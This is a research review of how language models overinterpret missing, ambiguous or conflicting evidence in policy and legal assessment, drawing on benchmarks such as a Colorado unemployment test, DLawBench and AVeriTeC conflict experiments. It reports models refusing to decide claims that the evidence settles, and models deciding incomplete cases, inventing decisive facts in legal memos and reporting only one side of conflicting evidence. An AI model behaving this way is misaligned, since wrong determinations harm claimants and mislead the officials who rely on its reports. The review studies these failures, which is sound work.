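# Overinterpretation by AI models when assessing incomplete or ambiguous policy evidence

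## What does it mean for a model to overinterpret policy evidence?

Overinterpretation means stating, scoring or deciding more than the source material supports. People often do this, and so do large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It matters in policy work because organisations increasingly use these models as assessors. They give the model a document, a claim or a case, along with a question or a set of criteria, and ask for a judgement. A model might check a company's technical documentation against the EU's AI Act, or decide whether a worker qualifies for unemployment benefit. Organisations use models for this partly to save money. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that a compliance assessment under the AI Act can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500 for each AI system.

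*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) uses the word "overinterpretation" to describe how three AI tools handled up to 300 documents on the American litigation over TikTok. The tools were ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, tested in July and August 2025. Most of their errors involved no invented names or figures. Instead, the tools presented a senator's opinion at a hearing as fact about TikTok's dangers, and added descriptions of articles, such as "written for a general audience", that had no basis in the text. The study covered 40 answers, all annotated by one author, so it is better evidence for the kind of error than for its frequency.

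### Missing, ambiguous and conflicting evidence

Evidence is missing when the source contains nothing on a point that the answer depends on. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, built a set of unemployment insurance cases around this situation, working with Colorado's labour department. In one of them an employer fires a worker over drug use at work, and the law sets five requirements for deciding the claim. With facts on all five, the case has an answer. Take one away and it doesn't. They write the gap as

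G = {r ∈ R : r is not satisfied by the facts F},

where R is the list of requirements, and an adjudicator should decide only when G is empty. (Read strictly, the formula would also catch a requirement that the facts plainly contradict, and such a case is decidable: the claimant loses. The gap that matters is a requirement that the facts leave open.) When there is a gap, the right response is an inconclusive verdict, meaning a permitted answer such as "not enough evidence" that declines to decide. Returning one, ideally with a note of what is missing, is deferral.

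Evidence is ambiguous when the source addresses the point in words that allow more than one reasonable reading. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of "harmful", which can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. It also counts vague words as ambiguous, because their boundaries are unclear even when their meaning is clear. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access to models, but the code does not specify what this means in practice (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

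Drafters often want such words, because they leave judges and agencies room to apply a general principle to varied cases. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) offers a way to measure how much room they leave. Raters read a policy with a set of realistic cases and judge whether it permits each one and whether it prohibits it. The ambiguity score is the raters' disagreement on each case, averaged over the set. The score therefore depends on the cases and the raters as well as the policy, and a sentence that is clear to one profession may be ambiguous to another.

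Evidence conflicts when the source contains material support both for and against the same conclusion. For example, a safety policy might promise yearly outside audits in its main text but make them optional in an annex. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) distinguishes conflicting from missing evidence by what would repair it. Finding the absent document may fill a gap, but in a conflict the model already has the evidence for both sides. This difference matters for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common way to have a model answer from documents, in which software searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt along with the question. Better retrieval can supply a missing fact, but it can't reconcile two passages that disagree unless it happens to find something that settles which one governs, such as a later date. Retrieval also doesn't guarantee that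 a model will defer judgment when facts are missing. Afane and colleagues note that a model can have the correct legal rule in its prompt and still issue a determination on incomplete facts.

Researchers use different names for forms of overinterpretation, depending on the kind of evidence they study. Afane and colleagues call it "presumptuousness" when a model decides without enough information, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model settles on one meaning where several are legitimate.

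### Which inferences does a text license?

A model can go beyond repeating what is on the page without overinterpreting it, since all reading involves inference and much of it is harmless. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose testing whether a reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. Suppose P says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes, although P never gives his age. A harder case is adding up the running times of three *Lord of the Rings* films and reporting 558 minutes for the trilogy. The arithmetic is simple, but the reader has to know that the trilogy consists of those three films and assume that all three figures refer to the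 theatrical editions.

Guidelines for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, set a similar standard. In the version that *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reproduces, a text entails a claim if a person reading it would typically infer that the claim is most likely true. Annotators could assume common knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive, but had to reject a claim if they couldn't infer every part of it. A checking prompt in *AttributionBench* (2024) explicitly warns against over-interpretation: a claim probably fails if supporting any part of it requires significant assumptions beyond what the reference clearly states.

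For policy material, the test should be whether a careful expert would accept the conclusion from this text alone. The reader must be an expert because a legitimate inference may depend on a definition or an exception that a lay reader would miss. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, call this inferential support and distinguish it from partial support, where the source backs only a narrower claim. The expert must judge from the text alone because what they already know about the company or the claimant is not evidence in the document.

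The test's weakness is that experts disagree. Marino and colleagues had three people with legal training score each of 120 documentation excerpts from 1 to 5 for probable compliance with an article of the AI Act. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On one excerpt about credit scoring, the three scores were 1, 5 and 5. Unless someone made a mistake, a split like that is a sign that the excerpt is ambiguous. A model that reports only one reading of an ambiguous excerpt has overinterpreted it, even if two of the three experts would agree with that reading.

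Requiring an explicit statement for every conclusion also causes misreadings. *Some of the tests were skipped* ordinarily conveys that others were not, and a reader who misses this has understood less than the text supports. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that thinking modes, in which a model works through intermediate reasoning before it answers, make models read "some" and "or" literally. In assessment, the corresponding failure is over-correction, where a model defers even when the evidence is sufficient to decide.

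### Fabrication, miscalibration and plain mistakes

Fabrication means inventing a source or its contents. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers submitted non-existent cases and quotations that ChatGPT had generated. Checking citations catches this kind of error, but not the one in an example from Taranukhin and Shwartz. Someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal, and a model answers yes, citing a real rule on the right topic. But 30 days is the default, and the next provision gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

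*Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) measures how often models' answers are correct when their quotations are genuine, partly with newer models than Hagar and colleagues used. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Mistral Medium 3.5, Gemma 4 26B and the older Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about firms from the firms' public records. They were told to quote exactly and to answer "undetermined" when the evidence was insufficient. Among the answers that could be scored as right or wrong and whose quotations all appeared word for word in the record, 49–73% were correct, depending on the model. The models produce the answer and the quotation together, and nothing in that process ensures that the answer follows from the quotation.

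Miscalibration is a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. A model that is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns 90% confidence is overconfident, regardless of how complete the evidence was. Afane and colleagues focus on an earlier step, where an assessor must decide whether there is enough evidence to answer at all. A model that assigns 60% confidence to "eligible" when the file lacks the decisive fact may be perfectly calibrated over many such cases, but it has still decided a claim that should have gone back for more fact-finding.

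A model can also make a plain mistake about evidence that settles the question, such as answering that a policy requires testing once a year when the policy requires it every six months. Directional overcommitment is a different error, in which the model answers yes or no, or supported or refuted, when the correct permitted answer is an inconclusive verdict.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI company writes in its safety policy that it "intends to work with external evaluators where appropriate". Someone asks an AI model assessing the policy whether the company commits to independent testing before every release, and the model answers yes. The policy sentence is invented, but its wording is ordinary. For example, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes its member firms' practices for implementing third-party assessments "where appropriate".

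The model can reach its answer only by treating an intention as a commitment. A company that intends to do something and later drops the plan has broken no promise. Human graders make this distinction. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria and gave "we may consider" less credit than "we will".

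It also has to read "where appropriate" as "always". The phrase sets a condition without specifying what meets it or who decides. The company could find outside evaluation inappropriate for every release without contradicting this sentence. Stelling and colleagues found similar wording in the policy of the AI company G42, which provides for outside expert advice on its assessments "as deemed appropriate". They gave it 25% on the criterion about outside vetting of how a company monitors its safeguards.

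That reading also requires assuming that working with evaluators means independent testing before release. Evaluators can also advise on the design of a test, comment on a finished report, or test a model that has been on sale for months. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists the timing of evaluations and external oversight as separate elements in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and a policy can contain either without the other. External evaluation isn't necessarily independent, either. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, and Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies they examined committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

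Each step looks small on its own, which is probably why readers miss the error. But if each of the three steps independently had an 80% chance of being right, all three would be right only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

The right verdict depends on whether the assessor has the whole policy. If it does, and the policy contains nothing else on the matter, "no such commitment" is a fair answer to the question of what the policy commits the company to. If the sentence is an excerpt, the commitment may be elsewhere, so the right verdict is inconclusive, with a note that the timing is missing and that "where appropriate" is ambiguous. The sentence doesn't support the conclusion that the company releases its models untested in either case. Overinterpretation can be harsh as well as generous, because companies may do more internally than they publish, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge about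 their own scores.

### Measuring the inflation

Suppose experts and a model both score a policy using a rubric, a written list of criteria that describes what earns each score. The rubric has ten criteria, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points.

| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 (35%) |
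| Model | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 (55%) |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +4 |

With a pass mark of 50%, the policy fails on the experts' scores and passes on the model's. The signed bias is the average of model score minus expert score, here 4/10 = +0.4, and is positive when the model is more generous. The overrating rate is the share of items that the model scores higher than the experts do, here four out of ten, or 40%. Both measures are useful because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. A model that scores four of the ten items one point too high and four others one point too low has a signed bias of zero but still overrates 40% of the items.

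Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, apply the same two measures, which they call "mean bias" and "overrate ratio", to models that grade search results from 0 to 3. On a 2019 test collection, Qwen-3-8B scored 47% of passages above the human label and 10% below it, with a mean bias of +0.46. The typical error resembled those in the table. Irrelevant passages rarely got the top mark but were often rated somewhat relevant. The study tested only four small open-weight models, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to the leading systems of late 2026.

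Many studies report a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the items. In the invented example, whenever the experts score one criterion above another, the model either does the same or gives both the same score. Spearman's rank correlation is about 0.85, which is high. But the statistic uses only the order of the scores, so a model that scored every item one point above the experts would get a perfect 1, provided the scale had room for the extra point.

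The same thing happens with real models. In *AIReg-Bench*, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had almost identical rank correlations with the median legal expert (0.842 and 0.838), but their signed biases on the five-point scale were +0.458 and −0.067. Anyone choosing between them on rank correlation alone would have picked GPT-4o, the more generous model. Neither model is current any more.

Cohen's kappa is less likely to mislead because it corrects the share of items on which two raters agree for the agreement expected by chance: κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). In the invented example, with 60% observed agreement and 32% expected by chance, kappa is about 0.41. A weighted version, which penalises large gaps more than small ones, gives about 0.73. Kappa falls both when a model inflates its scores and when it is too strict, so it can't replace signed bias.

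All of these figures take the experts' scores as the standard, but those scores are somewhat imprecise. Two of the six annotators in *AIReg-Bench* had opposing biases of −0.917 and +0.600 points, both larger in magnitude than GPT-4o's.

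## Do models decide cases when key facts are missing?

In a test that Stanford researchers published in April 2026, four leading AI systems decided most of the cases they should have left open. The test, an unemployment insurance benchmark by Afane and colleagues, has 250 questions. Some are about Colorado's rules in general, and others are about individual claims from people who quit, were fired for misconduct or may not be available for work. In 44% of the questions, the text contains every fact needed for an answer. For the other 139 questions (56%), the researchers removed between one and four decisive facts from complete scenarios, so the only correct verdict is "inconclusive".

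The systems were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents a user uploads. Through retrieval, all four received the state's statutes and regulations and the official guidance its adjudicators use.

| System | Correct on complete cases | Deferred on inconclusive cases | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 42% |
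| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 48% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 54% |

The four systems could apply the law when they had the facts, but they deferred only 15% of the time on average when a decisive fact was missing. A program that answered "inconclusive" to every question would have scored 56% overall, higher than any of the four.

For someone who acts on the answers, the results are worse than the overall scores suggest. Sonnet 4.5 answered about 93 of the 111 complete cases correctly, but it gave a definite answer to about 128 of the 139 inconclusive ones. So only about 40% of its definite answers were correct answers to complete cases, and nothing in the table suggests that a user could have told which ones they were.

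These figures depend partly on the prompt. The team told each system that it was an expert on Colorado unemployment law and should "provide clear determination and reasoning in one paragraph", but didn't mention that it could answer "inconclusive". When the team added instructions that included deferring if critical information was missing, GPT 5.2's deferral rate rose from 30% to 90%. The baseline therefore measures the systems' default behavior, which is well short of what they can do. The default still matters because a busy official who attached the manual and typed in a question would get roughly the same result. A human adjudicator given the original prompt would presumably still ask for the missing fact.

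Deferral was more common when more facts were missing, at least for GPT 5.2, which deferred on 70% of cases with four missing facts. With only one fact missing, Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM each deferred on 7%. Almost all the other results on incomplete cases were below 35%. The individual percentages are rough because the 139 cases were split into four groups, with few in each. Still, it makes sense that a single gap would be the hardest to notice, because a case with one missing fact reads almost exactly like a complete one.

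The systems also tended toward different wrong answers. Sonnet 4.5 answered "ineligible" in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases (68%), although none contained a disqualifying fact. The model may have treated missing information about a requirement as a failure to meet it, but the study didn't test that explanation. A wrong denial deprives claimants of income while they are out of work, and a wrong approval can also hurt them because the state may later demand the money back.

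### A pay cut with and without the missing facts

In one of the benchmark's scenarios, a claimant quit after their employer cut their pay from $35 to $25 an hour. The employer said the cut was permanent and blamed budget constraints. The claimant left within a week of the cut taking effect, and the usual rate for the job in the area is $32 to $38. The question is whether the claimant is eligible for benefits.

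The scenario leaves out facts needed to decide the claim under Colorado's guidance. The 29% pay cut seems to support the claim, since it leaves the claimant $7 below the bottom of the local range. But the guidance also requires that the cut was unreasonable and that the claimant objected to it and did not accept the new terms. To judge whether the cut was unreasonable, the adjudicator has to consider whether it applied only to this worker or to everyone in the same class, economic conditions, the employer's finances, and whether similar workers accepted the cut. The scenario mentions a tight budget but not whose pay the employer cut. The claimant quit within a week, which suggests they rejected the new terms, but the scenario mentions no objection.

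If the file also stated that nobody else's pay had changed, that the employer could have afforded the old rate, and that the claimant had objected in writing, an adjudicator could reasonably find the claimant eligible. If it stated instead that the employer had cut everyone's pay by the same percentage to avoid closing, and that the claimant's colleagues had accepted the cut, the case for benefits would be much weaker. Both versions are consistent with the original scenario, so a model that answers "eligible" from the original alone has assumed facts like those in the first version without any evidence for them.

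Afane and colleagues count a factor that the law requires an adjudicator to consider as a gap if the facts don't cover it. They don't count every omission. The pay-cut scenario also omits the claimant's past earnings and availability for work, which adjudicators routinely verify, but the team regards these checks as outside the focus of the test. Any benchmark needs some such rule, since no file mentions everything. But this means that the benchmark's builders partly decide which cases count as "complete", and a system that deferred because the claimant's earnings were unconfirmed would lose marks for raising a question that a real adjudicator would ask.

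The team also compared the models' answers on both versions of the case about drug use at work. The models decided the complete version correctly, but standard models still ruled on eligibility in the version that left one requirement open.

### A client who says little

The Colorado systems saw each file once and had to answer. A lawyer who lacks a fact can ask the client for it. In *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. They worked with 25 legal experts to turn 461 Chinese and American court cases into simulated consultations. One language model plays the client, working from the client's version of events and answering in one of four styles: cooperative, dependent, withdrawn or adversarial. The model under test plays the lawyer and has up to ten turns with the client before it submits a legal memo. A panel of other models then scores the conversation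 and the memo against the court record.

In one session, Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, acted as the lawyer for a withdrawn client. The client claimed that an online post about suspected child abuse had violated a child's rights to image, reputation and privacy. The client's replies averaged about 67 characters and avoided the most important points: whether the post had masked the child's face or given a real name, whether the authorities had confirmed the abuse, and who controlled the account.

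Kimi-K2.6 asked sensible questions about screenshots, links and complaints to the platform, but it didn't pursue these points. It submitted its memo with two turns left. In the memo, it described the post as showing the child's face and real name, treated the abuse report as fabricated, and assumed that the parents were entitled to sue. It then set out how to seek an apology, damages and deletion of the post. From the court record, the case appeared much harder, because the lawyer would have had to address the masking of the photo, the lack of clear identifying details and the public interest in reporting suspected abuse.

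The memo scored zero for handling the facts correctly and for resolving the legal issues, but 0.777 out of 1 for whether the conversation supported its claims. Most of what Kimi-K2.6 wrote had some basis in what the client had told it, but the parts it invented decided the case. According to Zhang and colleagues, a better lawyer would have responded to the client's reluctance with a checklist of open facts, and kept the client's denials and the unknowns separate from the confirmed facts.

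A model can also ask many questions and still go beyond the evidence. In another session, Claude Opus 4.6 advised a client who believed an employer owed them a larger bonus. It asked about contracts, salary records and changes of job, and every claim in its memo had support in the conversation. But no written policy or contract in the record established that the employer owed the bonus, and the model treated a figure on a pay slip as strong evidence that it did. The memo scored 0.1 for its handling of the facts and zero for the legal issues.

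Zhang and colleagues chose both sessions as illustrations, so the sessions don't show how often this happens. In the wider results, though, models gathered less information and reasoned less well with withdrawn or dependent clients than with cooperative ones. Adversarial clients caused much less trouble, perhaps because a client who argues still supplies information. AI judges assigned the scores, but legal experts agreed with them on 95.5% of the 422 rubric items the team checked.

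*DLawBench* also gives some evidence on newer models than those in the Colorado test. It was published in June 2026 and covers 26 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 came first, with 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning based on the consultation. GPT-5.2, which was also in the Colorado test, scored 0.499. But the two were almost level on asking the follow-up questions that the experts considered necessary, at 0.576 and 0.563. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.399 on this measure and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.355.

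This evidence is indirect, because a model could ask too few questions and still leave the unanswered points open in its memo. Even GPT-5.5 is also no longer its maker's latest model. But there is little reason to assume that newer models will defer more just because they are more capable. Afane and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, *AbstentionBench*, in which larger models were no better than smaller ones at declining to answer.

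### Deferring when the evidence is sufficient

Some systems also decline to decide when they have everything they need. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated fact-checker on 293 claims, most written from Wikipedia and the rest taken from real-world fact-checks. The fact-checker is built around Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. It retrieves passages, the model judges whether they support or refute a claim, and a set of rules checks the verdict.

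In the first part of the study, the system searched small collections of evidence that human annotators had already selected, so finding the right passage was easy. Of the 215 claims that the annotators had labelled as supported or refuted, the system returned "not enough information" for 34. In 33 of these, the model had the complete evidence, so it over-corrected on about 15% of the decidable claims.

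The model caused 15 of these 33 errors by abstaining. In the other 18, it reached a definite verdict, but the checking rules cancelled it. One rule requires an extra check when a claim reports what somebody said, which it detects by looking for verbs such as "said" and "declared". In a claim about Nigeria that 35% of revenue "goes to states", the software mistook "states" for a verb, and the extra check withheld a correct verdict. In other cases, the model's reasoning concluded "refuted" but it entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules detected the contradiction but could only replace the answer with "not enough information".

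Some of the model's abstentions look defensible. One passage describes *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, and the annotators took this to refute the claim that it is a horror film. The model declined to draw that conclusion, which seems reasonable because a film can be both. Other abstentions are harder to defend, such as failing to divide one stated number by another to check a percentage. Pavlíček and colleagues used Claude to sort these cases into types, and they treat this analysis as exploratory.

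Other models also abstained on decidable claims, often at higher rates. The team gave identical packets of evidence to ten open-weight models with 9 to 122 billion parameters. Counting verdicts that the rules cancelled, the models ended up with "not enough information" on 8% to 38% of the 215 decidable claims, and the 9-billion-parameter model had the lowest rate. The team didn't check whether these packets contained enough evidence, so some of the abstentions may have been correct.

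This is evidence that models don't always rush to a verdict. But in the same study, the error reversed when the team replaced the small collections with all of Wikipedia. The 9-billion-parameter model then gave definite verdicts on most of the claims that lacked evidence. The Wikipedia-based part of the test has 65 claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information". The system got 49 of them right with the small collections and 14 with the full encyclopedia. Of the 51 errors, 48 were definite verdicts and three were technical failures. In a further set of claims that the team hadn't used before, the system was right on 67 of the 238 with that label, or 28%.

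The small collections offer a likely explanation. For 39 of the 65 claims, they contained nothing on the subject, and the system made only one error. For the other 26, they contained passages about a related claim, and the system got 15 wrong. It was much better at recognising that it had no relevant material than at recognising that relevant material didn't settle the question. The full Wikipedia has a page on almost everything, so the easier cases, where there was no relevant material, disappeared.

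The Colorado cases resemble these harder ones, because every sentence in an incomplete file is about the claim in question. GPT 5.2's better performance with four missing facts fits this pattern. Another explanation for the Wikipedia result is that the full encyclopedia may contain evidence the annotators missed, so some of the new verdicts were justified. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check this. The model they used is also far smaller than the systems in the Colorado test. They cite earlier work by Joren and colleagues in which small models sometimes abstained despite having sufficient context, while large models tended to answer when the context was insufficient. If that holds more widely, the Colorado results are the better guide to what a leading system does by default.

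### Withheld facts and real files

Withholding a fact from a complete case makes a model's answer easier to judge. The researchers know what is missing and that the right verdict is now "inconclusive", so they can count a definite answer as an error without debating whether the file was sufficient. With real files, experts might disagree about that.

But real files are rarely incomplete in such a tidy way. A file can be missing one fact, vague about another and contradictory about a third. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in which eight Colorado adjudicators worked on 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. The adjudicators read what the worker and the employer had submitted and chose whether to send follow-up questions, but they didn't decide the claims. Magesh and colleagues explain that a claimant might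 mention worries about staffing and safety in passing, and the adjudicator then has to find out whether these were serious enough to justify quitting. An employer might also dispute the worker's account, or not respond at all.

It is hard to predict whether models would do better or worse on such files. A blank employer form or an open disagreement shows that something is unresolved, while an edited scenario gives no hint that a sentence is missing. But real files also contain a lot of irrelevant material, which could hide a gap. Afane and colleagues acknowledge that their inconclusive cases are neater than real ones and suggest testing on actual adjudication records. They didn't test human adjudicators on the same 250 questions, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 8% to 30%.

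The benchmark probably understates how common incomplete files are. In the trial, adjudicators asked for more information in 87% of claims, whether or not they had an AI tool to help them write the questions. If 87% of a caseload were undecidable at first reading, and the models performed as they did on the benchmark, Sonnet 4.5's overall accuracy would fall from 42% to about 18% and GPT 5.2's from 54% to about 37%. These estimates are rough because the trial covered only people who had quit, leaving out undisputed layoffs, which often need no follow-up. The adjudicators also did not have their usual backlog, and they may sometimes have asked a question just to confirm what they already believed.

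The trial also suggests that models can be useful on incomplete files if their task is to find the gaps. Magesh and colleagues trained a small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on questions that experienced adjudicators had asked. Quality reviewers then compared the model's unedited questions with the ones the agency had sent, without knowing which were which. They preferred the model's in 54% of 90 comparisons and the agency's in 31%, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. The tool did not clearly improve the average speed or quality of the work of adjudicators in the trial.

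Afane and colleagues have released their code and the Colorado questions, so anyone can test a newer model on those questions. They haven't released the state's internal guides, which set out many of the facts an adjudicator needs. A team without those guides would have to rely on public law, so a change in the deferral rate could come from the different materials, the newer model, or both.

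## What do models do when the evidence conflicts?

Models often pick a side, even when they are allowed to answer "conflicting". The most detailed evidence comes from a June 2026 study by Xu, which gave each model a claim, the evidence on it and four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, and conflicting. On claims that annotators had labelled as conflicting, four recent models answered "supported" or "refuted" 21% to 48% of the time, although Xu had instructed them to prefer "conflicting" for mixed evidence.

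Xu calls this error directional overcommitment. Let D = {supported, refuted} be the verdicts that take a side and N = {not enough information, conflicting} the verdicts that don't. A model overcommits when

verdict ∈ D and correct label ∈ N.

The error has two forms. A model may take a side on insufficient evidence, as the Colorado systems did with incomplete claims. Or it may report only one side when its prompt contains evidence for both, which Xu calls "cherry-pick override". Better retrieval mainly helps with the first form, so a team that responds to too many definite verdicts by improving its search engine may fix only some of them.

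One claim in the test was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. According to part of the evidence, masks don't restrict oxygen in healthy people. According to another part, prolonged use of N-95 masks could raise carbon dioxide levels in patients with lung disease. The dataset's label is "conflicting", but a panel of three models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96 out of 1. That answer is defensible, since the claim doesn't mention lung disease and high carbon dioxide isn't the same as low oxygen. But a patient with lung disease who saw only the verdict would miss the evidence about carbon dioxide.

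A clearer case is the claim that "chain migration" lets one person bring dozens of relatives to the United States. According to the evidence, an immigrant can't directly sponsor an aunt, uncle or cousin, but a naturalised citizen can sponsor a parent, who can later sponsor siblings. The panel again answered "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.91. That verdict is right about direct sponsorship but leaves out the indirect route.

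### How often models take a side

Xu's main test set has 285 claims from *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims with evidence from the web. Of these, 150 are labelled "conflicting", 35 "not enough information", 50 "supported" and 50 "refuted". Human annotators had already selected the evidence the models received, so a one-sided verdict can't be due to how a model searched.

The panel consisted of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and its verdict was the majority vote. Xu then tested four newer models individually.

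| Model | Took a side on conflicting claims | Same, with neutral instructions | Took a side on insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-model panel | 18.7% | not tested | 17% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 29% |

Mistral Small 4 also called 18% of the one-sided claims conflicting and gave the right verdict on only 68% of them, compared with 87% for Claude Sonnet 5, so its low rate doesn't make it the best assessor.

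The instructions made a large difference. In the main test, Xu listed four situations that call for "conflicting", told the models not to reduce a mixed case to "refuted", and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". In the neutral version, Xu only named the four labels and briefly explained each. The newer models' rates rose to between 59% and 64% with the neutral version, so Xu treats the main results as a lower bound.

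The neutral figures are probably closer to what a casual user would get, but some of the increase may come from AVeriTeC's unusual definition of conflicting evidence. The dataset's full name for the label is "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking", and Xu's longer instructions apply it to claims that are literally true but omit context that would change the impression they give. A model without that explanation could reasonably call such a claim "supported".

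Models also took sides when the evidence was insufficient, so the error isn't specific to conflict. On AVeriTeC, all four newer models did this somewhat less often than they took sides on conflicting evidence. On Xu's other test set, three of the four did it more often. That set has 250 claims built from a dataset called VitaminC, and its conflicting evidence consists of one sentence for the claim and one against. The models took a side on 24% to 38% of its conflicting claims.

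All these rates are far below those in the Colorado test, where the systems decided 70% to 92% of the incomplete cases. The most likely reason is that Xu listed "not enough information" as a permitted answer, while the original Colorado prompt didn't include such an option.

### Do the models notice the conflict?

A model might take a side because it has misread the evidence as one-sided. To check this, Xu gave each model the same claim and evidence in a fresh conversation and asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. The model had to quote a passage for each and was not asked for a verdict.

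GPT-5.6 Terra found evidence on both sides of 29 of the 44 conflicting claims it had wrongly decided (66%), and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45 (62%). They reported evidence on both sides for only 8% and 12%, respectively, of the one-sided claims they had decided correctly, so they weren't just agreeing with the question.

Xu decided in advance to count the probe for a model only if the model found both sides in at least 70% of the claims it had labeled as conflicting. The other two models fell below that threshold (56% for gpt-oss-120b and 54% for Mistral Small 4), so Xu drew no conclusion about why they took sides.

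The probe shows that two models could identify the conflict when asked about it. It doesn't show that they had identified it while producing the verdict, because the question itself directs attention to both sides. Another of Xu's experiments partly addresses this problem by having each model list the evidence for and against the claim, then give its verdict with the list available. GPT-5.6 Terra still took a side on 27 claims with conflicting evidence, and for 18 of them its own list included evidence against the side it took. Claude Sonnet 5 took a side on 33 such claims, and its list included opposing evidence for 23 of them.

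Researchers have found the same gap in other kinds of conflict. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), models were told to adopt two incompatible personas. When asked directly whether the personas were compatible, they raised the conflict in 96% of answers, but during ordinary tasks they stated the incompatibility in only 7% and mentioned some tension in another 43%. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), models were given documents that contradicted what they already knew. Gemini and Qwen models in particular sometimes flagged the tension but then adopted the document's answer.

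Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, studied two very small models, with about a billion parameters each. They found one internal signal that tracked which of two contradictory documents the answer would follow, and a separate one that tracked whether the answer would mention the disagreement. Even when they told the smaller model, a version of Qwen, to describe any conflict before answering, it did so only 35% of the time. In one case, the documents dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and 1989, and the model answered 1989 without mentioning the conflict. When they adjusted the internal signals directly, the model acknowledged the conflict in 46 of 109 cases where the instruction alone had failed. Much larger models may work differently, but the result suggests that choosing a source and disclosing the choice can be separate steps.

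### What Xu's remedies left unsolved

The simplest remedy is to offer models a "conflicting" label. With only "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information" available, Claude Haiku 4.5 took a side on 84% of the conflicting claims and the panel on 89%. With "conflicting" added, the panel's rate fell to 18.7%. But Xu added the label together with detailed instructions for using it, so the label alone doesn't explain the whole drop. The newer models had the label with neutral instructions and still took a side on about six in ten conflicting claims. With the label added, the panel also wrongly called 17% of the one-sided claims conflicting.

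Stronger wording prevented between 23 and 57 errors per model on the 150 conflicting claims. A shorter version kept the definition of "conflicting" and the warning against reducing mixed cases to "refuted", but dropped the list of situations and the examples. It worked about as well for GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, but the two open-weight models did much worse with it. Xu is inconsistent about the side effects on one-sided claims, writing in one passage that the stronger wording reduced false "conflicting" verdicts and in another that the neutral wording did. The reported figures seem to fit the second account, with 2 to 15 fewer false "conflicting" verdicts per 100 claims under the neutral wording.

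A panel's majority vote can overrule a model that answered correctly. Xu had all three models' votes for 27 of the panel's errors on conflicting claims. In 14 of them, all three models took the same side, and in the other 13, two models outvoted the third. One of those 13 was the claim that waving the British flag will lead to arrest for breach of the peace. The evidence contradicted this as a general rule but described restrictions and controversy in Northern Ireland. One model correctly answered "conflicting", but the other two answered "refuted". Xu also tried a rule under which a single "conflicting" vote blocked a definite verdict.

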